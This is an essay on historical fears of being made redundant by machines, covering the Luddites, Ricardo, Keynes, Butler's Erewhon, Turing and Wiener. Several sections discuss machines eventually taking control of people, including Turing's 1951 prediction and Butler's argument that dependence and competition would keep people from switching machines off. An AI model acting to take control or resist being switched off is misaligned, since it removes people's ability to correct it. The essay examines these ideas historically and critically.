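# The fear of being made redundant by intelligent machines, and whether it should drive or restrain AI development

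## What do people fear when they fear being made redundant by machines?

To be redundant is to be no longer needed. In everyday British speech, a worker becomes redundant when an employer no longer needs the job. The word has long had a wider sense too, in which a redundant person has nothing to contribute that a machine cannot supply. The economist David Ricardo warned in 1821, in a chapter added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, that machinery could "render the population redundant". People have feared both kinds of redundancy since at least the textile machines of Britain's Industrial Revolution, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the fear among people whose work is writing, judging and deciding.

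People who fear being made redundant by machines usually fear several losses at once. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which has since drawn more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asks whether people should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", whether they should develop minds that might "obsolete and replace us", and whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". These questions concern different losses. One is the loss of a job and its income. Another is the loss of standing, which a person suffers when a machine does their work better, or when others come to believe that it does. A third is the loss of control, when people can no longer direct or correct what machines do, or what institutions run by machines do.

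### A translator and a ministry

Translators have already experienced the first two of these losses. At the end of 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed members of Quebec's professional association (*Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, 2026). Many respondents reported losing work, and many said they now spend less time translating from scratch and more time correcting machine output. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were thinking of it and 52.8% were not. Only 175 of roughly 2,750 members finished the questionnaire, so the percentages are at best a rough guide to the profession.

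Mao and Zheng (2025), in *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?*, studied translators' professional standing. They interviewed 41 translators and analysed 268 survey responses, with questions on whether AI lowers clients' respect, leaves skills unused or makes society value translation less. None of these questions concerned pay. Translators who relied heavily on AI for the most expert parts of their work tended to report more damage to their professional identity, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show which came first. Translators who knew the tools well and trusted their own expertise accepted AI more readily.

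People can lose standing at work while keeping their income, or the reverse. A bank's staff translator might keep her full salary but spend the day tidying a system's drafts, while colleagues who used to ask her advice ask the system instead. A freelance translator might lose half his clients because they accept a cheaper, clumsier machine version. He might then be unable to pay his rent, even though anyone able to judge still thinks him the better translator. People still control the software in both cases, and the bank could switch its system off tomorrow.

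In one hypothetical case, a ministry that decides claims for disability benefit buys a system to recommend decisions and dismisses no one. The officials keep their titles, their pay and the public's respect, and they sign what the system recommends. After some years, no official can decide a claim unaided or explain a refusal, and a minister who wants to change the policy finds nobody who can make the system apply the change. The ministry has lost control even though all its officials still have jobs. In another case, a ministry dismisses half its clerks but keeps control, because it writes the rules that the system applies, checks a sample of cases by hand and overturns bad decisions.

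Both ministries are invented, and in practice one loss can lead to another. Workers whom nobody needs cannot strike, for instance, so they may lose influence along with their jobs. But an argument about one of these fears does not automatically apply to the others, and much of the writing on machines and redundancy shifts between them. The older debate was about work, while the novelist Samuel Butler in the 1860s and the mathematician Alan Turing around 1950 wrote mainly about control.

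### The Luddites

Calling anyone who dislikes new technology a "Luddite" is unfair to the original Luddites, skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. *Writings of the Luddites* (Binfield, 2004) describes what set off the first attacks, in the stocking trade around Nottingham. Employers were using wide knitting frames to make cheap cloth, which they cut and sewed into stockings instead of having each stocking knitted in one piece. They were also hiring "colts", workers who had not served the legally required seven-year apprenticeship.

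In *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, dated 1 January of that year, the knitters threatened to destroy specific frames: those that made "spurious articles" and those whose owners did not pay the agreed prices. They complained of the "discredit and utter ruin of our trade", which covers both standing and income. These workers also did not think the machines did better work than they did. In Yorkshire, where the Luddites attacked frames for shearing woollen cloth, Binfield notes that the machines could not match the quality of hand work. The croppers who did that work by hand were in the same position as the freelance translator.

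Machines were also only part of the trouble. Binfield gives more weight to food prices and to wartime trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets. The attacks died away, Binfield points out, once the government lifted the restrictions, food became somewhat cheaper and some employers made concessions on wages. Force also helped end the attacks. According to the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the government sent troops, machine-breaking became a capital crime, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813.

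### Ricardo changes his mind

Ricardo at first thought fears like the Luddites' were mistaken. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He reasoned that a machine might put workers in one trade out of work, but the capital that had paid them would still exist, and its owner would use it to hire people for something else. Two years later he withdrew this claim in a new chapter, "On Machinery", writing that the workers' belief that machines often hurt them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

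Ricardo gives the example of a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes out each year in wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half the men to building a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. He takes his usual £2,000 and has £5,500 left to pay wages. His capital is still £20,000, and if the machine yields enough to keep his profit at £2,000, he is no worse off. But the fund for wages has fallen from £13,000 to £5,500, which leaves more than half the workers without jobs. Ricardo concluded that he had been wrong to assume that whatever raised the income of owners must also raise the total output from which workers live.

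The economist J. R. McCulloch, in *McCulloch to Ricardo* (a letter of June 1821), objected that a machine would never reduce output, because nobody builds one unless it makes goods cheaper, and a fall in output would make them more expensive. Ricardo replied nine days later that even if he granted the point about prices, there would still be fewer goods, with nothing produced in their place, and somebody would have to go without. He added that if machines could do all the work, "there would be no demand for labour", and only people with capital would be entitled to consume anything.

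Ricardo accepted the workers' fear, but in the same chapter he argued that governments should not hold machinery back. His example assumed a sudden invention, whereas real inventions spread gradually, and owners who saved their larger gains would in time hire again. And if one country discouraged machines, capital would move abroad and employ nobody at home.

### Why some machines create work and others destroy it

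Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the cotton industry probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery, though no document records the moment. Mechanisation in cotton first helped handloom weavers and later hurt them. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by the mid-1790s. This displaced spinners, but it also produced so much cheap yarn that weavers were in demand and lived well for some twenty years. After the power loom arrived, handloom weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, and its buying power more than halved.

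The power loom cannot explain all of that fall. Acemoglu and Johnson's own figures show piece rates for weaving dropping soon after 1800, and Britain still had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 to 240,000 between 1806 and 1820. Most of these people kept weaving, but for longer hours and much less money, so a count of the unemployed would have missed most of the damage.

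Economists now describe the two lessons as two effects of the same event. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines. When a machine takes over a task that people did, demand for labour falls, which they call the displacement effect. But the machine also makes production cheaper, which raises output and incomes, and people who can afford more will pay for more of the work that machines do not do. This is the productivity effect. Total wages equal the value of output multiplied by labour's share of it, and automation raises the value of output but lowers labour's share.

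Suppose ten tasks each account for a tenth of the value of a product, and people do six of them. Labour's share is 60%. If a machine takes over one more task, the share drops to 50%, and the total wage bill falls unless the value of output rises by at least a fifth. A highly productive machine may well raise output that much, but one barely better than the cheap workers it replaces will not. This is why Acemoglu and Restrepo think mediocre automation is more likely to reduce the demand for labour. They add that demand can also rise when new tasks emerge in which people have the advantage, such as the engineering and clerical jobs of the nineteenth century, though nothing in the theory guarantees that such tasks will appear in time.

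In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression set in, John Maynard Keynes gave the name "technological unemployment" to unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and forecast that living standards in the richer countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. He worried more about how people would fill their leisure in that future.

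Keynes's definition compares how fast we find ways to save labour with how fast we find new uses for it, and he offered little reason to think that the second must catch up. He reasoned mostly from the growth of capital and technical efficiency, which shows that there will be more to go round but not who will receive it. A problem he called "temporary" can also last a long time. Acemoglu and Johnson cite estimates that British wages took longer than an average working life to reflect the gains of the Industrial Revolution.

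### Control over the machine and control over its owners

Ricardo's letter and Keynes's essay describe almost the same world, in which machines do most of the work. In Ricardo's version only capitalists eat, while in Keynes's nearly everyone is comfortable. The machines might be identical in both, but different people have a claim on what they produce.

People mean two things by control. Technical control is the ability to make a machine do what its operators intend and to correct it when it does not. Social control here means power over who owns the machines, how they are used and who receives the income. The knitting frames of 1811 did what their operators wanted, so the Luddites had no complaint about technical control. Cotton spinners had complained to Parliament about social control by 1780. They said that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor", meaning the small spinning machines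 that fitted in a cottage, while the rich generally owned the larger patent machines. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that early industrial workers gained so little partly because they had no power to claim more. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law barred workers from bargaining together. Weavers who moved into factories also gave up control of their hours.

Either kind of control can exist without the other. The first ministry's problem is technical, at least at first. A perfectly obedient system could still let a few owners dispense with everyone else. Some recent proposals require both kinds of control. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the text of a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Its signatories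 would lift the ban only after meeting a technical condition, broad scientific agreement that development can proceed safely and controllably, and a social one, "strong public buy-in".

People who share these fears have drawn very different conclusions from them. The main responses are these:

- Stop. The superintelligence statement belongs here, although its signatories would stop one kind of AI and only until their conditions hold.
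- Slow down. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Stopping, pausing and slowing are all forms of restraint.
- Steer, which means changing which machines people build, so that more of them assist workers and fewer replace them. Several signatories quoted by Hardin want tools for medicine and science in place of machines that could do everything.
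- Build the machines and learn to control them. The Future of Life Institute letter leans this way too, since its signatories wanted laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety rules.
- Build faster, either because the benefits are worth the risk or because a rival will build the machine anyway. Ricardo's warning about capital going abroad is an early version of the second reason, though he used it only to argue against holding back.

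## What did Samuel Butler and Alan Turing expect machines to take from people?

In 1863, about eighty years before the first electronic computer, Samuel Butler called on people to destroy every machine in existence. He was 27 and farming sheep in New Zealand. *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter on 13 June under the heading "Darwin Among the Machines", less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler signed it "Cellarius" (The Marginalian, 2022).

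In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treated machines as a kind of life with its own family tree. The lever and the pulley were its primitive ancestors, and the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People were improving machines much faster than plants and animals change, and were giving them more and more power to regulate themselves. Butler thought this power would in time do for machines what intellect had done for humans, and concluded that people were building their own successors.

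Butler did not expect machines to put anyone out of work, because they could not breed, feed or repair themselves. He thought they would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and would probably treat them well. But people would lose their supremacy, and he thought they were already losing it, since more of them each day spent their lives tending machines. He concluded that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", which Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reprints as a serious warning. He argued that if society could no longer manage without machines, this proved the servitude had begun.

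That reply is insufficient, because people also depend on wheat without being governed by it. Butler needed to show that depending on machines would lead people to obey them, and he made a better attempt nine years later.

### The Book of the Machines

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller crosses a mountain range into a country that has banned machinery, and officials confiscate his watch. He learns that a scholar had persuaded the country to do this centuries before, in a treatise called "The Book of the Machines". Butler gives the treatise three chapters. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

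1. Machines have little or no consciousness now, but the same was once true of everything on Earth, so nobody can rule out that they will acquire it.
2. They have changed more in the last thousand years than animals have in millions.
3. People already depend on them. If all tools, clothes and mechanical knowledge vanished at once, humanity would die out within six weeks.
4. People also compete with one another, and whoever neglects the best machines falls behind, so nobody can safely stop improving them alone.
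5. The change will be too gradual to provoke a revolt. Most people will accept any arrangement that gives them cheaper food and clothing.
6. People should therefore act while the machines are still weak. "I fear none of the existing machines", the scholar writes. He fears the speed at which they are turning into something else.

The fourth step adds an explanation that the 1863 letter lacked. A farmer who would rather not buy a threshing machine has to buy one if his neighbours have one, and in that sense the machines dictate to him even though they have no desires. This pressure is also why the remedy has to cover a whole country. Ricardo's worry about capital moving abroad does not arise in Erewhon, which is hidden behind mountains and has no foreign rivals.

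The scholar asks for less than Butler did in 1863. Since people cannot live without any machines, he would destroy only the inventions of the last three hundred years and forbid new ones. The Erewhonians settle on 271 years, after a long argument over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen used to press laundry.

Only one Erewhonian writer makes a serious attempt to answer the treatise. He argues that machines cannot supplant people because they are extra limbs, and therefore part of people. Unlike other animals, people have many detached limbs, which they pick up when they need them. A man digging with a spade has in effect lengthened his forearm.

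The comparison to limbs fits a spade, which does nothing until somebody lifts it, better than it fits the self-regulating machines that worried Butler's scholar. The writer who makes the comparison also admits that some people have many more limbs than others, and that a rich man who can hire a special train is a more highly developed creature than a poor man who has only his legs. If machines are limbs, they add to the power of whoever owns them, and people who own none have little reason to feel reassured. The Erewhonians side with the scholar, and the quarrel over machines leads to civil war.

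### Was Butler joking?

Butler had tried out both positions before he wrote the novel. "Lucubratio Ebria", a companion to the 1863 letter that appears in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), already treats machines as additions to the human body. Some reviewers of *Erewhon* took the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. In a preface to the second edition, Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and hinted that he had been mocking people who misuse analogies.

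Readers still disagree about whether Butler was serious. In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks he was ridiculing opponents of the machine age. The Marginalian treats him as a prophet, and the American mathematician Norbert Wiener drew on him in his own warnings.

Proudfoot is surely right about the ban. Butler is joking when he makes the law depend on the age of a mangle, and when he has the Erewhonians treat an inventor as though he had typhus, which is a crime in their country. But he could mock the remedy without having made up the problem. Whether he was serious doesn't affect the strength of the steps about dependence and competition, and neither step requires machines to be alive.

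### Turing's masters and servants

*Erewhon* was a favourite of the young Alan Turing, and his mother thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine. By 1946 he was designing a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and newspapers had begun to write about "electronic brains". Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes press predictions from those years that such machines would "make many people now essential redundant". The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, wrote to *The Times* to reassure readers that the new machines would not replace thought but would increase the need for it.

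In a February 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, Turing said he expected the ACE, an electronic computer he had designed, to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", which then meant people who did calculations by hand. He thought large-scale hand computing would die out, but he also expected new work. The machine would take on problems too big to attempt by hand, and many able mathematicians would be needed to prepare the problems and work out how large the errors could get. The lecture is reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland.

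Turing divided the people who would work with the machine into "masters", who would write its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards, collect its data and repair it. He did not expect this arrangement to last. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters were at risk too, because once any technique becomes routine, somebody can write it out as instructions for the machine. Butler had expected people to keep the jobs of feeding and repairing machines, which would give the machines a reason to keep people, but Turing expected machines to take those jobs first.

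Turing thought the masters might refuse to let this happen. They would make their work seem mysterious and offer excuses "couched in well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone proposed to automate it. He called this reaction "a very real danger", but expressed no regret about the masters losing their jobs.

Turing's accusation is easy to make against any expert who says that a machine cannot do the job, but some of those experts are right. The Yorkshire croppers, for example, did better work by hand than the shearing frames did. His remark about routine suggests a fair test. If someone can write down the instructions and a machine can then do the work as well as the expert did, the expert was wrong, whatever the motive.

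Turing's 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery" begins with five reasons why people deny that machines could be intelligent. The first is that they do not want to admit that humanity could have intellectual rivals. Turing added that intellectual people are as prone to this as anyone, since "they have more to lose". The second is a religious feeling that building such machines would be impious. Turing called both reasons "purely emotional" and said they did not need refuting, although building the machines might change some minds. But he conceded that nobody could ignore these reasons entirely, and that anyone influenced by them, apparently including himself, would be left "feeling rather uneasy about the whole project".

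### Jefferson's objection

Turing soon met a determined opponent in Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing now worked. On 9 June 1949 Jefferson gave a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons, which the *British Medical Journal* published that month as *The mind of mechanical man* (1949). In its best-known passage, which Crosthwaite (2011) quotes in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*, Jefferson argued that a machine could be called the equal of a brain only if it wrote a sonnet or composed a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had done so.

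Jefferson also had a political objection to the idea that human thought is mechanical. He thought it lent itself to political dogmas that would make people unhappy, and that it wore away religious beliefs on which good conduct depended. So the harm he feared would come from believing in thinking machines, whether or not anyone ever built one. He was defending the standing of human beings in general, but also his profession's territory, since he complained that physicists and mathematicians were intruding on a subject that belonged to doctors. This looks a little like the behaviour Turing had predicted in 1947, except that Jefferson didn't resort to gibberish. He stated plainly what would change his mind, even if nobody could easily check whether a machine had met his condition.

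*The Times* reported the lecture and printed Turing's answer the next day. He saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He did not rule out sonnets, though he granted that another machine would be the best judge of a machine's sonnet. Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, wrote to the paper urging responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from this programme, and mentioned the precautions Butler's Erewhonians took against hostile machines.

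Jefferson and Turing took part in a seminar at Manchester that October, and rough notes of it survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. According to the notes, the mathematician Max Newman argued that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines, and that people would have to investigate it by experiment.

### Heads in the sand

Turing's best-known paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", appeared in the philosophical journal *Mind* in 1950. One objection he considers, which he calls "heads in the sand", is that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope that machines cannot think. He thought this too flimsy to refute. He wrote that people who felt this way needed consolation, which they might look for in the transmigration of souls. He again suspected that intellectuals felt it most strongly, because they value the power of thinking highly and base their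 belief in human superiority on it.

This is a fair reply to people who deny that machines can think, because a dreadful consequence is no evidence that something is impossible. But a person can accept that thinking machines are possible and conclude that nobody should build them because the consequences would be dreadful. Butler's scholar makes this argument, which Turing did not answer.

### Two radio talks

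Turing discussed the consequences most directly in two BBC radio talks in 1951. He gave the first, "Can Digital Computers Think?", on 15 May in a series by five British computer pioneers. The series aired on the Third Programme, a highbrow station whose typical broadcast drew about 90,000 listeners. No recordings survive, so *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs the series from transcripts.

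Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge physicist, had opened the series by reassuring the audience that a computer carries out "literally and blindly" what a programmer has thought out for it. Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, unless it has broken down, but he denied that people must therefore know what their orders will lead to. Jones explains that Turing used this point to argue that a machine could be original. Although Turing did not say so, the point also undermines Hartree's reassurance, because someone who cannot foresee what a machine will do has less control over it than the word "order" suggests.

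Turing asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. Even if they could keep it subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He noted that the pig or the rat might also overtake us one day, though nobody worries about that. He thought machines were a much closer prospect and that, if they overtook people at all, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years.

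Here people lose only their standing, and keep their work and their control. Martin Armstrong, who reviewed the talk for the BBC's weekly magazine *The Listener*, also disliked the idea of a thinking machine, but said it did not frighten him. He thought the idea was a misuse of words.

Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester, and it ends much less comfortably. Turing asks his listeners to suppose that intelligent machines are a real possibility and to consider what would follow from building them. He then reasons like this:

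1. There would be great opposition, as there was to Galileo, and some of it would come from intellectuals "afraid of being put out of a job".
2. The intellectuals would probably be mistaken. They would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying and to keep their own intelligence up to the machines' standard.
3. This would be hard work, because once machines had begun to think they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
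4. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.
5. At some stage, therefore, we should expect them to take control, in the way that Butler describes in *Erewhon*.

Turing's prediction that machines would take over does not strictly contradict his earlier suggestion that people would have useful work, though a listener might well feel that it does. People can be busy without being in charge, as Butler's machine-tenders were, and Turing's "at some stage" allows for a period of useful work before the machines take over.

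Turing's promise that there will be plenty to do shows that intellectuals need not be idle, but not that anyone would need them. A student who struggles to follow a lecture is working hard, but nobody pays him for it, and the lecturer could manage without him. Similarly, if the machines do the thinking, employers have little reason to pay people for trying to keep up with them. Some intellectuals might make a living by explaining the machines' results to everyone else, but only until the machines could explain themselves better. Turing expected intellectuals to be busy because the machines would be so far ahead, but that is a reason to think that nobody would need them. His answer is also hard to reconcile with his 1947 lecture, in which the masters were liable to lose their jobs.

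Turing's argument also has a gap before its last step. Superior intelligence does not by itself give anyone control, and in his May talk Turing had pictured people keeping hold of the power switch. He did not explain why they would not use it. Butler's scholar argued that people would depend on the machines too much to turn them off, and that anyone who did so alone would lose out to rivals. Turing may have meant his listeners to supply this answer when he mentioned *Erewhon*.

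### How serious was Turing?

Copeland, in his commentary in *The Essential Turing*, called the vision of machines taking control "comic-strip stuff". The article from Oxford University Press likewise presents Turing as a voice of sanity mocking the alarmists, and its main evidence is that he cited a satirical novel. It also reports that he called the prospect of machines superseding people "remote", but his full phrase, which Proudfoot quotes, was "remote but not astronomically remote". He added that the prospect could certainly give us anxiety, which he would hardly have said if he were merely making fun of the fear.

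Proudfoot describes Turing's attitude as gently mocking but partly serious, and suggests that he almost welcomed the idea of humanity being humbled. Her reading fits the May talk well. She notes that he refused to offer the usual "grain of comfort", a promise that some human trait would always be beyond machines.

Some historians go further and read the jokes as satire of intellectuals who guard their power. On this reading, Turing looked forward to machines that would make intellectual work routine and so bring intellectuals down to the level of everyone else. There is good evidence for part of this. In 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951 he singled out masters or intellectuals as the people with most to lose, and a friend from Cambridge recalled that he was often joking and serious at once.

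The satirical reading explains Turing's remarks about jobs better than his remarks about control. He was no longer talking about professors when he said that people would feel humbled "as a species" and that machines would take control. Some who read him as a satirist also think he hoped the machines would spread power more evenly, though the support for that is thin. Newman remembered him joking that proud owners would one day repeat the funny things their machines had said, as parents do with children, which at least implies that ordinary people would own them. But Turing did not discuss who would own the machines or receive the income they produced in any of these lectures and talks.

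Turing was also inconsistent about timing. In May 1951 he thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer questions so well that an examiner would find it very hard to tell from a person. In January 1952 he debated Jefferson again in a BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, and that year he said such a machine was at least a hundred years away.

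Whichever reading is right, Turing proposed neither a halt nor a method of control. He mentioned turning off the power only in passing, and never asked how people could make sure they would be able to. He ended his 1950 paper by hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, and suggested that researchers start with chess or with teaching a machine English. The one thing he hoped nobody would put much effort into was giving machines a human shape, which he thought would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

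## Did Norbert Wiener want automation stopped or controlled?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), feared that machines would take people's work and later also feared that people would be unable to correct the machines in time. During the Second World War he worked on predicting the paths of aircraft so that anti-aircraft guns could hit them. Afterwards he coined the name "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct what it does next. Wiener saw that a fast computer connected to sensors and motors could run a factory this way.

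Wiener put most of his effort into asking who would control automatic machines, and later whether anyone could control them. He never campaigned for a general ban, though he refused to work on some of the machines and once offered to help a trade union suppress them.

### Competing with a mechanical slave

Wiener set out his economic argument in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). An automatic machine, he wrote, has most of the economic properties of a slave, and people who compete with slave labour have to accept the conditions of slave labour. This had already happened to men who dug with a pick and shovel, who could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected computers to devalue the brain in the same way, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and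 administrators might survive, but once the change was complete, the average person would have "nothing to sell that it is worth anyone's money to buy".

A machine can limit the wage for work done by hand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a steam shovel costs $100 a day, including its driver, fuel and a share of its purchase price, and moves 500 cubic yards of earth. Each yard then costs 20 cents, so a man who can dig ten yards a day by hand can charge at most $2 a day, even if he needs more to live on. If a better shovel halves the cost per yard, he can charge only $1.

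So the argument works for a single task if the machine does the job as well as a person and costs little enough. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener noted that the largest computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, mostly because nearly every one was a new design. He expected prices to fall, and thought a standard model good enough to control a factory might cost only a few thousand. An expert would have to write its instructions, but in most cases only once. Wiener thought corner groceries and garages would not be automated, because their work was too small in scale or too varied, but he expected office work to be, since "the machine plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor".

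It is easier to show that machines can outcompete a worker at one task than that they will do so throughout his working life. A digger who cannot compete with a steam shovel may still find work laying bricks. Wiener called "competition" the key word of his argument, but he did little to show that displaced workers would face competition from machines in every other job.

The forum essay *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* criticises Wiener for ignoring that displaced workers can move to other jobs, and borrows an example about hot dogs. Suppose a sausage takes two units of labour and a bun takes one, so 30 units of labour produce ten hot dogs. If automation cuts the labour in a sausage to one unit, some sausage makers can move to making buns, and the same 30 units produce 15 hot dogs with everyone still employed.

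But the example assumes that no machine makes buns. Several people who replied to the essay defended Wiener. One pointed out that horses were once economically useful too, and another argued that he meant machines that could do any job an average person could. If such machines cost less than a person needs to live on, workers won't be helped by moving from sausages to buns. Wiener's conclusion therefore holds if machines can do nearly everything employers would pay an average person to do, which is a demanding condition.

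He wrongly expected much simpler machines to have this effect soon. He estimated that automatic control would take ten to twenty years to become established, or less than five if the United States fought a major power such as Russia. He thought the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". In August 1950, less than two months into the Korean War, the *Brooklyn Daily Eagle* reported his fear of a "decade or more of ruin and despair", in an article reprinted on the website Afflictor.

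No such depression followed. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who became Wiener's best-known critic, later gave two reasons in draft comments for an editor of Wiener's papers (Samuel, 1981). He wrote that most people in the early 1950s had underestimated how hard it was to connect computers to the physical world, and how much even menial factory work depended on sight. He also thought that without the growing economy's "insatiable demand" for data processing, computers would have displaced more office workers than factory workers. This second reason is the productivity effect, for which Wiener had made little allowance.

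### The letter to Walter Reuther

In *Cybernetics*, Wiener argued that the answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling, which he expected to take planning and struggle. He therefore spoke to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), an American federation of trade unions. They were sympathetic but could take the matter no further. Wiener thought union officials knew a great deal about wages and workplace disputes but were unprepared for questions about whether there would be any work.

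Wiener tried again on 13 August 1949, with a letter to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers (online as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). A leading industrial corporation had asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He told Reuther that, on technical grounds, he would have advised the company to build a small, cheap, fast computer and feed it readings from photoelectric cells, thermometers and other instruments. The computer would turn shafts to operate machinery, and sensors would send the shafts' positions back to it.

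Manufacturers could mass-produce this apparatus and adapt it to many industries, and Wiener had no doubt that it would lead to "the factory without employees". He gave the example of the automobile assembly line, where many of Reuther's members worked. He wrote that under the existing owners, the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He guessed that a crisis would come in ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the forces.

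Wiener had turned the company down "unconditionally", but he did not think this was enough, because someone else would soon give it the same advice. He asked Reuther to adopt a policy and promised to support either of two:

- The union could get ahead of the corporations by taking part in making the machines, with the profits going to an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour.
- The union could decide on the "complete" suppression of the ideas.

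If Reuther did nothing, Wiener would probably have to look for an employer with a liberal and honest labour policy, but he admitted he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep hold of the technology.

His offer to support suppression is surprising, because two years earlier he had written: "We do not even have the choice of suppressing these new technical developments." He had argued then that if conscientious people withheld their work, the subject would pass to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Perhaps he thought a big union could suppress the technology even though a few scientists could not. Yet he warned Reuther in the same letter that the ideas were "very much in the air". The Erewhonians in Butler's novel could at least pass a law binding everyone in their country, whereas a car workers' union had no power over engineers in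 other industries or countries.

Union ownership was the more promising idea because it was meant to change who received the income from machines, even though they would still displace workers. If an automatic plant saved a million dollars a year in wages, the union could pay that money to the people who had lost their jobs. The cotton spinners of 1780 had similarly distinguished the small jennies of the poor from the larger machines of the rich. But the union would have needed a lot of capital, and workers outside it would have been no better off. The union might even have had the same reasons as any other owner to put them out of work.

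Reuther telegraphed within days that he was deeply interested and would like to meet once his union had finished negotiating with Ford. But an account quoted in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's approaches to labour never produced the coordinated planning he thought necessary. Reuther's union neither went into the business of making the machines nor tried to suppress them. By the mid-1950s Reuther and other CIO leaders were publicly warning about automation and pressing Congress to investigate it.

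Employers were scornful of these fears. According to Time's *Automation*, Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of U.S. Steel, called them "just plain silly". He pointed out that the number of telephone operators in the United States had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950, although more and more callers were dialling for themselves. The number of accountants had risen by 71% while office machines were improving quickly. These figures show that an industry can automate and still hire more people if it grows fast enough, but not how long this will last. Handloom weavers could have cited similar figures during their twenty good years before the power loom.

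### What Wiener refused, and why

In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly*, Wiener had already refused to give a researcher at an aircraft corporation a copy of one of his wartime papers for a guided missile project. He argued that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki scientists could no longer assume that sharing information was innocent, and that spreading knowledge of a weapon made its use practically certain. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. He did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists".

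Wiener did not expect his refusal to stop the missile. The paper belonged to the government, and he told the researcher to request it from them. He called his refusal a protest for form's sake, and said he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question so that other scientists could decide for themselves. He did not favour secrecy either, and warned that continuing wartime restrictions on scientists in peacetime would eventually kill science.

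Wiener thought the automatic factory might free people from dull and unpleasant work, and he was willing to help build it if the right people owned it. By contrast, he would not help anyone build missiles, because he saw no good use for them.

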